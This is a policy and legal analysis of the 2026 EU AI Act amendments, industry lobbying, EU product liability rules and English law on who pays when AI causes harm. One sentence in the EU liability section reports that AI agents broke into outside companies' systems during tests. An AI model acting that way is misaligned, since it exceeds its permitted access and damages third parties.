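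The Omnibus kept the assessment, but deployers may now refer to their data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts of it, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire that allows this. The 2024 text already treated the two assessments as complementary, so insurers have somewhat less paperwork but still have to consider the same risks.

Banks and insurers also supported the Commission's plan to stop requiring providers to register AI systems exempted from the high-risk rules. A system in a high-risk area is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider makes that judgement and must enter the system in a public EU database. Insurance Europe argued that most insurers' systems in the high-risk areas do only preparatory work, such as extracting data and summarising documents. It cited a Commission estimate that 222,750 companies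 might have to register systems and that exempting 20% of them would save up to €148,500 a year. That is about €3.33 for each of the 44,550 exempted companies, so cost was a weak argument for the change. Parliament and the Council kept registration but deleted two items from the form, including the summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption.

The AI literacy duty had a similar outcome. The 2024 Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage literacy, and AFME agreed that central authorities should lead. The final Article 4 leaves the duty with companies but weakens it. They must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level.

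AFME also pointed out that the literacy duty does not cover providers of general-purpose models. This is still true, because Article 4 covers only providers and deployers of AI systems. A bank that uses a chatbot therefore has a literacy duty, while a laboratory that sells only access to a model does not. A laboratory that also sells a chatbot has the duty as the provider of that system, which narrows the gap.

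The Omnibus does let deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. Data protection law restricts the use of such data, which makes it difficult to check whether a system treats groups differently. The 2024 Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary. Insurance Europe and GDV welcomed the change. Under the new rule, the retailer could test its own hiring results by race, though it has no obligation to do so. It could not pass the applicants' sensitive data to the software firm, because the new article forbids access by other parties. If it found a gap, it might still depend on the firm to look for the cause without those data.

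The two associations wanted financial authorities to supervise their members' AI. The 2024 Act already made those authorities responsible for high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, unless a member state chose another authority. AFME wanted them to take the lead on all AI that banks use, including hiring software. The Omnibus did not extend their role that far. It gave the EU's AI Office exclusive authority over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, except financial institutions' systems covered by the existing rule. AFME had addressed its request to the member states, some of which had yet to appoint authorities, so the request remains open under the final text.

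### Machinery leaves the Act's direct rules and medical devices stay

Manufacturers obtained the largest sector exemption. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. Products under a Section A law must meet both that law and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products under a Section B law. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the product law.

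*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the example of a forklift whose AI system should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

Under Section A, the forklift's manufacturer would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under Section B, it must comply only with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, and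 either Parliament or the Council can block them.

Moving a product to Section B removes more than a duplicate safety check, because the Commission does not have to carry over Articles 25 and 26, which contain the suppliers' duty to cooperate and the deployer's duties. The AI Act therefore no longer requires the warehouse that uses the forklift to assign trained overseers, keep logs or inform workers, though workplace-safety law still applies. The manufacturer loses its right under the Act to a written agreement with the company that supplied the braking system's AI.

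Ståhl and Romani object that the change leaves workers' protections uncertain until 2028, and that technical standards cannot replace legal guarantees in the meantime. However, the AI Act's rules for Section A products will not start before August 2028 either. Machinery faces the additional risk that the Commission may be late or write weaker requirements, whereas the Act's own rules would have started automatically. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to keep assessing risks and follow current science and technology, partly to avoid liability.

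The main request of the VDMA, which represents machinery manufacturers, had been the move to Section B. In an undated paper on a compromise by the Council presidency, it said it would rather keep the original Act than accept a halfway solution. It also wanted a narrower definition of "safety component", the term used to decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. It does not include the VDMA's additional wording to exclude parts that a machine needs to function.

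The evidence of influence on the machinery exemption is stronger than a match between a request and the final text. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had promised at the Hannover trade fair to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions. Talks failed on 28 April, and the deal of 7 May included the exemption. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the medical technology association, attributed the exemption to "sustained pressure from Germany". MedTech Europe had no success of its own to claim, which makes its account more credible. But this evidence concerns the German government and does not establish how much the VDMA influenced Merz.

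In *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026), MedTech Europe also asked for the same move to Section B for medical devices. Parliament supported it, but the final compromise did not include it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Device makers may get a substitute, because by August 2027 the Commission must specify where a Section A product law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act duties can be limited.

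A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would still move medical devices to Section B, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. MedTech Europe says the devices would remain fully subject to the AI requirements through medical-device law. The German Medical Association (2026) points out that most of the AI Act's provisions would no longer apply to these devices. Both can be correct, because the effect depends on what legislators write into the medical-device rules.

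In March, MedTech Europe called a start date of 2 August 2028 unrealistic and asked instead for a date two years after standards, guidance and testing bodies were ready. In June, it said the postponement to 2 August 2028 reflected one of its key recommendations (MedTech Europe, 2026).

### The requests compared with the law

The table groups the main requests by how they would have changed the members' duties. A request for supervision by financial authorities comes closest to a sector exemption, although the AI Act's rules would still apply.

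| Request | Made by | Kind | In the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start date for high-risk duties | AFME, Insurance Europe, GDV | Delay | Yes |
| More time if standards are late | AFME, Insurance Europe | Delay | No |
| Remove the rights assessment | Insurance Europe, GDV | Lighter duty | No |
| Combine it with the data protection assessment | Insurance Europe | Lighter duty | Partly; deployers may reuse text |
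| End registration of exempted systems | AFME, Insurance Europe, GDV | Lighter duty | No; a shorter form |
| Central authorities to lead on AI literacy | AFME | Lighter duty | Partly; companies keep a weaker duty |
| Exclude traditional statistical models from "AI" | GDV | Lighter duty | No |
| Oversight by financial authorities | AFME, Insurance Europe | Sector exemption | Partly; existing role kept |
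| Move machinery to Section B | VDMA | Sector exemption | Yes |
| Narrow "safety component" | VDMA | Lighter duty | Partly; not its full wording |
| Move medical devices to Section B | MedTech Europe | Sector exemption | No |
| Start two years after the system is ready | MedTech Europe | Delay | No; fixed date of August 2028 |

None of these requests would have moved a duty to a model provider or obtained information from one. On this evidence, financial firms mainly sought lighter duties for themselves. The Commission had presented its proposal as a simplification, which may have discouraged requests for new duties. Banks may also have preferred to get information from their suppliers through contracts or financial regulators.

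AFME's comments on labelling AI-generated content show the same preference. The Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. AFME noted that a bank could count as a provider if it built a general-purpose model into its own system and generated content with it, even for internal use. AFME asked for extra time for new systems built on general-purpose AI already on sale, rather than asking legislators to make the model's supplier responsible for the marking. The Omnibus gave extra time, until 2 December 2026, only to systems on the market before 2 August. A bank that launched its own system in September had to comply immediately, even if the chatbot it built on had until December.

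The amendments did not change Articles 53 and 55, which contain the model providers' own duties, but they strengthened Article 25, which governs cooperation between companies in the AI value chain. The duty to agree in writing on information and technical access now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. If a company turns another firm's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give access for testing. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Chatbot companies can still opt out of this duty in their terms.

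The finance associations did not ask for these changes in their papers, but some of their members will benefit. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on an AI laboratory's model can demand a written agreement with the laboratory, though a retailer that buys a finished hiring product still cannot.

The Omnibus also divides responsibility according to what each party controls in its new ban on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images. A provider breaks the ban if its system foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, and is not responsible for safeguards the provider should have built.

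### Whether technology companies drove the amendments

Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, attribute the Commission's proposal mainly to large technology companies. Their *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with industry papers. The mixed association DigitalEurope had asked for an end to registration, Google for wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias, and Meta for a pause in applying the Act. The study also reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

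The study makes an exception for insurers, calling their lobbying decisive in a proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made entirely by computer. Insurance Europe (2026) replied that it had asked for clarity on how existing rules apply, and that customers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. But the study quotes an earlier Insurance Europe request that Article 22 be a right for the individual "and not an ex-ante prohibition", which sounds like more than a clarification. The reply does not address the AI Act, and the GDPR change belongs to a separate proposal. Two technology associations named in the study gave no substantive answer, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *CCIA did not respond* and *Dot Europe did not respond*.

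The proposal is strikingly similar to the technology industry's papers, but this cannot show whose lobbying mattered, because banks and insurers supported several of the same changes. DigitalEurope also lobbied alongside manufacturers. After the May deal, DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026) praised the machinery exemption and claimed it would save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in its first year.

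The study also appeared before Parliament and the Council changed the proposal. They restored the registration requirement, whose removal Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now had called "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". They also rejected a start date tied to the completion of standards. The technology associations DigitalEurope and CCIA had wanted at least twelve months after the standards or guidance appeared. Banks and insurers had asked for a fixed date, and the final law is closer to their position on this point, although legislators had their own reasons to prefer certainty.

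Rights and consumer groups also had objections beyond registration. The Center for Democracy and Technology, as quoted in the lobbying study, warned that the delay would also hinder the Act's bans on the most dangerous systems. After the May deal, Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that consumer advocates feared weaker protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, instead considers the Act too demanding and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the changes for banks and insurers better than those for machinery, where deployers lost most of their duties under the Act.

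## EU compensation law: one directive withdrawn, another taking effect

Neither the AI Act nor its 2026 amendments give an injured person a right to compensation. The Commission addressed compensation separately in September 2022, when it proposed two directives, which are EU laws that each member state has to write into its national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue companies whose carelessness led an AI system to cause harm. The other proposal revised the 1985 Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. The revision became law in 2024 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

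### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

Someone who sues a company for carelessness must prove both the carelessness and that it caused the damage. When an AI system is involved, proving the causal link can be nearly impossible for an outsider. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) kept each country's definitions of fault and damage and changed only the rules of evidence.

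Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to hand over evidence about a high-risk system if the claimant showed that the claim was plausible. The claimant could have requested the order before suing, once the company had refused to cooperate. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty in question.

The court would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output led to the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. Defendants could have rebutted the presumption in every case.

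What counted as fault depended on the company's role. For the provider of a high-risk system, fault included poor training data, inadequate accuracy and a design that prevented effective human oversight. For a deployer, it included ignoring the instructions, failing to monitor the system and feeding it irrelevant data. In the hiring example, an applicant could have used the presumption against the software firm for its training data and against the retailer for misusing the product. The Commission revised the text in July 2024 to match the final AI Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the revision increased deployers' responsibility.

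### Who opposed it and who defended it

The Commission had consulted the public from October 2021 to January 2022 and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both easing the burden of proof and introducing liability without fault, with compulsory insurance. Most businesses considered liability without fault disproportionate. More of them, particularly small firms, supported easing the burden of proof, though they warned against shifting all of it to the defendant. The Commission's proposal left out liability without fault, as most businesses wanted, and deferred the issue to a review five years after the directive took effect. It instead relied on presumptions that defendants could rebut, which the Commission called the "least interventionist tool".

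The insurers' federation, Insurance Europe (2024), nevertheless called for the proposal's withdrawal that October and set out its reasons more fully in a January 2025 paper. Insurers both use AI and sell liability cover to the companies that make and use it, and the paper argues mostly from their position as sellers of cover. Insurance Europe objected that the vague threshold for disclosure would encourage lawsuits, raise premiums and deter insurers from offering cover. It also objected that a breach of the AI Act would count as fault even where it would not under national law. If the proposal survived, the federation wanted it limited to actual failures of high-risk systems.

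Insurance Europe's main argument in 2025 was that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered AI, so legislators should wait and see how it worked. The federation had also been wary of that directive in 2022, when it warned that substantial changes to product liability could make some risks hard to insure (Intelligent Insurer, *Major rule changes could undermine insurers’ ability to cover certain risks*, 2022). In its 2025 paper, the federation said there was "no proof" that losses outside product liability would be central to future AI claims. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which treats credit scoring and hiring as high-risk areas even though the harm there is rarely physical.

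Twelve other associations made the same request on 29 January 2025, in MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). They included technology associations, such as CCIA Europe and the Business Software Alliance, and associations representing makers of medical devices, medicines, machinery and household appliances. No banking or hospital association signed. The associations argued that the directive would disrupt the contracts that divide responsibility among companies in a supply chain. But the proposal covered only non-contractual claims, so companies could have gone on dividing the cost among themselves as before, though the total might have changed.

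In April 2025, after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the proposal, the consumer federation BEUC, CDT Europe, Mozilla and three other groups protested in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), but they conceded that the text "could be improved". They asked for new rules that would include liability without fault. They also pointed out that the revised Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination and allows no claim against a bank or insurer that only uses another company's AI.

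### Why the Commission withdrew it

Shortly before the Commission moved to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, Axel Voss, the centre-right German member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, published a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). A six-week consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that the Commission said it would consider whether to propose something else. It formally withdrew the proposal in October.

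The announcement came less than two weeks after the twelve associations' statement. They got what they asked for, but the public record doesn't show how much their request mattered. There were other reasons to expect the proposal to fail. Member states have long resisted common rules on civil liability, and Parliament was divided. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a chronology of the proposal, the internal market committee later called the law premature and unnecessary. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised European AI rules at a Paris summit just before the announcement, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

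### Who is liable under the revised Product Liability Directive

The surviving law is Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). It settles a long dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

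The manufacturer is liable. Manufacturers include companies that develop a product, have someone else develop it, sell it under their own name or build it for their own use. Under the preamble, providers of AI systems also count as manufacturers. A hospital that only uses a device it bought is not a manufacturer, but one that builds its own diagnostic software may be. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

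A company that makes a defective component is liable alongside the company that built it into the final product. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, so an AI laboratory's general-purpose model could well be one, although the directive does not mention such models. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects and has no claim under the directive against whoever wrote it.

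A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then putting it into service. Where product-safety law sets no test for this, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases or alters the danger. Adjusting a setting that the manufacturer provided would rarely qualify. Even after a substantial modification, the deployer is not liable if it proves that the harm came from a part of the product that the modification did not affect.

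Manufacturers remain responsible for software they control after the sale. Normally a company can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update it supplied or authorised, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The preamble applies the same principle to machine-learning algorithms that keep changing once sold.

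Claimants still have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but they get much of the help that the withdrawn proposal would have given in fault cases. A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When a case is too complex to prove in the usual way, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule.

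Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

The new directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the 1985 directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a product launched on 9 December. In May the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but one that is substantially modified by a software update counts as new.

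Member states have to pass their own laws by 9 December, and Austria will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the government consulted on a draft until 12 November but had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. People generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, an injured person there will depend on the existing statute and on how far judges can interpret it to fit the new rules.

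### A faulty AI component in a medical device

In a hypothetical case, a hospital treats a patient with a pump that doses insulin automatically. A software supplier sold the pump's manufacturer the AI component that calculates the dose. After the sale, the supplier issues an update with the manufacturer's consent. The update misreads certain blood-sugar values, the pump gives too much insulin, and the patient suffers an injury with damages of €200,000.

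The patient can sue the pump manufacturer, the supplier or both, and does not have to prove that either was careless. The pump manufacturer cannot object that the defect arose after the sale, because it consented to the update. The supplier has a defence if the defect came from the pump's design or from the manufacturer's instructions, for instance if the manufacturer specified the wrong sensor. Either company can avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law excludes that defence.

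If the supplier built its component on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model, the patient might also sue the laboratory, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. The laboratory would probably reply that a general-purpose model was never meant to calculate insulin doses and that the supplier's design was at fault.

The hospital is not liable under the directive, though the patient may have a negligence claim against it under national law. Even if a nurse had ignored an alarm, the manufacturers would still owe the patient the full €200,000, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce their liability under the directive. National law may allow them to recover a share from the hospital afterwards.

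The manufacturers are jointly and severally liable, and no contract or national law can cap what they owe the patient. Contracts can still affect who ultimately bears the cost. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree with a small software company not to seek repayment from it. For larger suppliers, the effect of such terms depends on national law. In the table, the pump manufacturer has paid the patient in full, and a court attributes 80% of the responsibility to the supplier.

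| Agreement between the two companies | Pump manufacturer bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| None | €40,000 | €160,000 |
| Enforceable cap of €50,000 on repayment | €150,000 | €50,000 |
| Small supplier, full waiver | €200,000 | €0 |

### A biased loan refusal

In the second case, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm. The system underrates women with interrupted careers, and the bank refuses a mortgage to an applicant who could have afforded it. She borrows €200,000 elsewhere at an interest rate half a percentage point higher, which adds about €1,000 to her interest in the first year.

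She has no claim against anyone under the new directive, because neither financial loss nor discrimination is enough to support one. This is true even if she can clearly show that the software was faulty, and even if the bank built the system itself and is therefore its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same gap for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

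The applicant's remaining legal claims are mainly against the bank, which made the decision and dealt with her. She may not even know which company supplied the software. National laws based on the EU's equal-treatment directives help her more than the civil-society letter suggests. In cases of sex or race discrimination in services, once she shows facts that point to discrimination, the bank has to prove that there was none. Data protection law may also give her a claim. But if the system had misjudged her for a reason unrelated to a protected characteristic, such as a badly processed payment record, she might have to prove the bank's fault under ordinary national law.

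The AI Liability Directive would have helped her most against the software firm. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so a court could have ordered both companies to disclose evidence. If the documents showed that the firm's training data broke the AI Act's quality rules, the court could have presumed that this caused the low score. She could have used the same presumption against the bank if it had, for example, ignored warnings in the software's instructions.

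Even so, she might have lost. The proposal created no new right to damages, so national law would still have had to recognise her kind of loss. *Anatomy of a Fall* also points to a passage in the preamble that excluded damage from a human assessment when the AI system had only given advice. A bank could have argued that its loan officer made the final decision. The article suggests judges might have rejected this argument where the score largely determined the result, as the EU's Court of Justice had done in a data protection case about the German credit agency Schufa.

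EU law therefore lets a person with a physical injury pursue companies far up the supply chain, while someone who loses a loan or a job must rely mostly on the deployer's liability under other laws. This is especially awkward for insurers, who asked for the withdrawal. They avoided easier claims against themselves and the companies they insure, but they also helped defeat a law that would have made it easier for their customers to sue insurers' software suppliers. An insurer or bank that pays for a supplier's mistake must now rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the money.

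### The proposal for a single liable operator

Before the Commission made its proposals, Parliament had asked for stronger rules, calling in a 2020 resolution for liability without fault for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft law defined operators to include both those who use a system and those who supply continuing data and technical support for it, and made them jointly liable. A European Parliament research study of September 2024 favoured a mixture of liability with and without fault. It also recommended covering general-purpose AI and replacing the directive with a regulation on all software, which would apply directly in every member state.

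The Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini went further in a 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, proposing liability without fault for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. An injured person would know whom to sue without having to find out whether the model, the product or its use had gone wrong. The operator would carry insurance and try to recover the compensation from whichever supplier was at fault. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications is much better able than a rejected applicant to sue the software firm, and the bank chose the software.

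Insurance Europe objected to compulsory insurance, which usually accompanies proposals for liability without fault. Car insurance works because cars present similar risks and a public register identifies their owners. AI systems have very different uses, insurers have little data on the losses, and no register identifies the operators. The federation also feared that companies with guaranteed cover would take fewer precautions. These objections are weaker against liability without fault itself, which can exist without compulsory insurance. *Anatomy of a Fall* warns that such liability may be disproportionate for users without technical expertise. For example, a dental practice would owe the same compensation as a hospital group for an error in software that neither could inspect.

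If the bank is the single operator, it also has good reason to choose its software carefully and check the results. The software firm and the laboratory have a similar reason to guard against harm only if the bank can recover its losses from them, and liability caps like those in the large laboratories' terms would often prevent this. A single-operator rule would need to limit such caps to give the companies that can correct a model a reason to do so. Naming the provider as operator would avoid that problem, but would make the provider liable when banks misuse its product.

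The debate resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names Voss among the members of Parliament who see gaps in the law. In a debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended the withdrawal (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Socialists and Greens mainly want AI companies to pay for harm their models cause, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. Such a law could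 make a laboratory liable when its agent damages another company's systems. Companies cannot claim for that damage under the Product Liability Directive. The refused borrower would benefit only if the new law also covered discrimination and financial loss.

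## The United Kingdom: existing law, financial firms and their AI suppliers

The United Kingdom has no general statute on who must pay when an AI system causes harm, and the EU laws on AI and product liability do not protect a patient or borrower in England. An English court would decide such a claim under contract law, negligence law (which compensates people harmed by someone's carelessness), and older statutes on matters such as discrimination and defective goods. The main exception is self-driving cars, because Parliament has passed two Acts that set out who is responsible for them.

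The UK does not look close to passing a general AI law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. His list does not include compensation, and for now judges and sector regulators will decide how suppliers and users of AI share responsibility.

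### A prediction of what judges would decide

Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has therefore tried to work out how judges would apply existing law. It published a draft in January 2026 and the final Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July. Lavy, Munden and other barristers wrote the statement, which covers only harm that nobody intended. It leaves out data protection, intellectual property and the special issues that arise when public authorities use AI.

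The statement does not bind any court, but it will probably carry weight. Whittaker, a solicitor who sat on its expert group, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Whittaker also describes the taskforce as an industry-led body with the task of promoting English law for technology. It found that English law can cope, as a body with that task was always likely to. A year earlier, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, sounded less sure. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) raised the possibility of "liability gaps", in which an AI system does harm and no person or company is liable.

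According to the statement, when companies have a contract, it is likely to decide most questions of liability between them. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, describes software firms as a "squeezed middle" because they may have to accept liability to their customers that they cannot pass on to the laboratory whose model they use. In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. A company that signed another's standard terms can often challenge an unreasonable cap on liability under the Act, but it has to go to court to do so.

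People outside the contract usually have to rely on negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. The statement gives the example of a radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the tool. The firm that built the tool may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice.

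The laboratory that trained the underlying model faces much less legal risk. The taskforce thinks the laboratory is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a patient would find it hard to show that the laboratory should have foreseen this one.

Microsoft and OpenAI made much the same argument about the EU's AI Act in 2022. It again applies poorly to faults that arise in training, because a laboratory may be able to foresee those even if it cannot foresee the product. The argument is also weaker if the laboratory advertised its model for the task that went wrong. Claims of this kind remain possible under the statement, because it makes liability depend on whether the particular use was foreseeable.

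A company can be liable for creating a "source of danger" that somebody else exploits, but the taskforce expects this to be rare for general-purpose AI and compares the developer to a manufacturer of knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage than misuse of a knife. A system's autonomy may matter more in the long run. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input.

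### A hospital that pays for its supplier's fault

Deployers can be liable in England even when they have done nothing wrong. Hospitals owe their patients, and employers owe their workers, a non-delegable duty, which they cannot escape by handing the work to someone else. If an NHS trust buys a faulty diagnostic tool, it can be liable to a patient injured as a result, even if it took every reasonable precaution.

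The trust can then claim a contribution from the supplier under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. If the patient's damages are £300,000 and the court finds the software firm that built the tool entirely at fault, the trust pays the patient and can recover up to £300,000 from the firm. But the Act allows such a claim only against someone who is also liable for the patient's injury. If the error came from the laboratory's model, the laboratory may have owed the patient no duty of care, in which case the trust cannot claim a contribution from it. Unless the software firm was careless in choosing or testing the model, the trust can then recover money only under its contracts, and it probably has none with the laboratory.

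Liability without fault would help, and Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products. But the taskforce thinks the Act covers AI built into a physical product, such as a robot, and probably not software sold on its own or as an online service. The EU's revised directive covers both. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review the Act, including its treatment of software.

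Purely financial loss is even harder to recover, because English courts rarely award damages for it in negligence unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant. In England, the woman whose bank refused her a mortgage because of a biased score would probably bring her claim under the Equality Act 2010, mainly against the bank.

### From the January draft to the July text

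The taskforce kept its main conclusions after the consultation but added a lot of detail. The table draws on comparisons of the versions by two law firms, Mishcon de Reya (*AI and liability*, 2026) and Mills & Reeve (*FutureProof*, 2026).

| Topic | January draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that a hospital or employer cannot delegate | Not discussed | The hospital or employer is likely to be liable for a supplier's fault and can claim a contribution |
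| Harm with several causes | "But for" test, with possible exceptions | Adds "material contribution" as another route |
| Claimants who were careless themselves | Not discussed | Courts can reduce their damages |
| Defamation by AI | Depends on who is the "primary" or "secondary" publisher | Depends on who took part in or authorised publication |

The first change makes deployers' position look worse, but the duty already existed and the draft had left it out. The second could help injured people. Normally a claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. An AI system can make this impossible, because nobody can say what it would have done with better data or a different instruction. Suppose a flawed model, a badly designed screen and a hurried nurse each contributed to an overdose, but none was sufficient or necessary to cause it. Under the material-contribution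 approach, the patient would only have to show that a party's carelessness contributed materially to the injury.

The taskforce also suggests that parties could rerun a system with different inputs to test what caused an error, and that a court may draw conclusions against a defendant who failed to keep records. A hospital or bank therefore has a reason to keep logs even though no British AI statute requires it to. But a laboratory may replace the model before trial, in which case the parties can rerun it only if someone kept the old version.

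The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members act for injured people, had asked for more on causation. In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), it warned that if nobody knew how courts would treat causation, law firms would see the cases as too risky and claimants would struggle to find a lawyer. It also feared that a court might treat behaviour a system had learned for itself as a new event, for which neither the laboratory nor the software firm was responsible. The final text discusses causation at greater length, but it says only that there is "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply the more generous approaches to AI, which offers little reassurance to a law firm deciding whether to risk its own money on a case.

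The association also objected to an example in which an AI-equipped fridge catches fire. The taskforce thought it made no difference whether the AI or an electrical part was to blame, since the fridge was defective either way. The lawyers replied that the manufacturer might blame the supplier of the AI chip, which would probably be abroad. This worry seems overstated, because under the 1987 Act a dangerous component makes the fridge itself defective and its manufacturer liable. Their point about evidence is stronger, because an owner whose fridge catches fire after a software update has the burnt fridge but no access to the software.

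The Law Society, which represents solicitors, also asked for more clarity. Before the final text appeared, its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that the law on AI harm needed to be clearer as professionals used AI more. The society later welcomed the statement for providing "much needed clarity" (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026, *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*). The final text did not lighten solicitors' duties, and it puts more emphasis than the draft on a professional's duty to investigate an AI system before using it and to check its output. A professional may also be negligent for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. One of the examples is a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for reviewing a huge set of documents.

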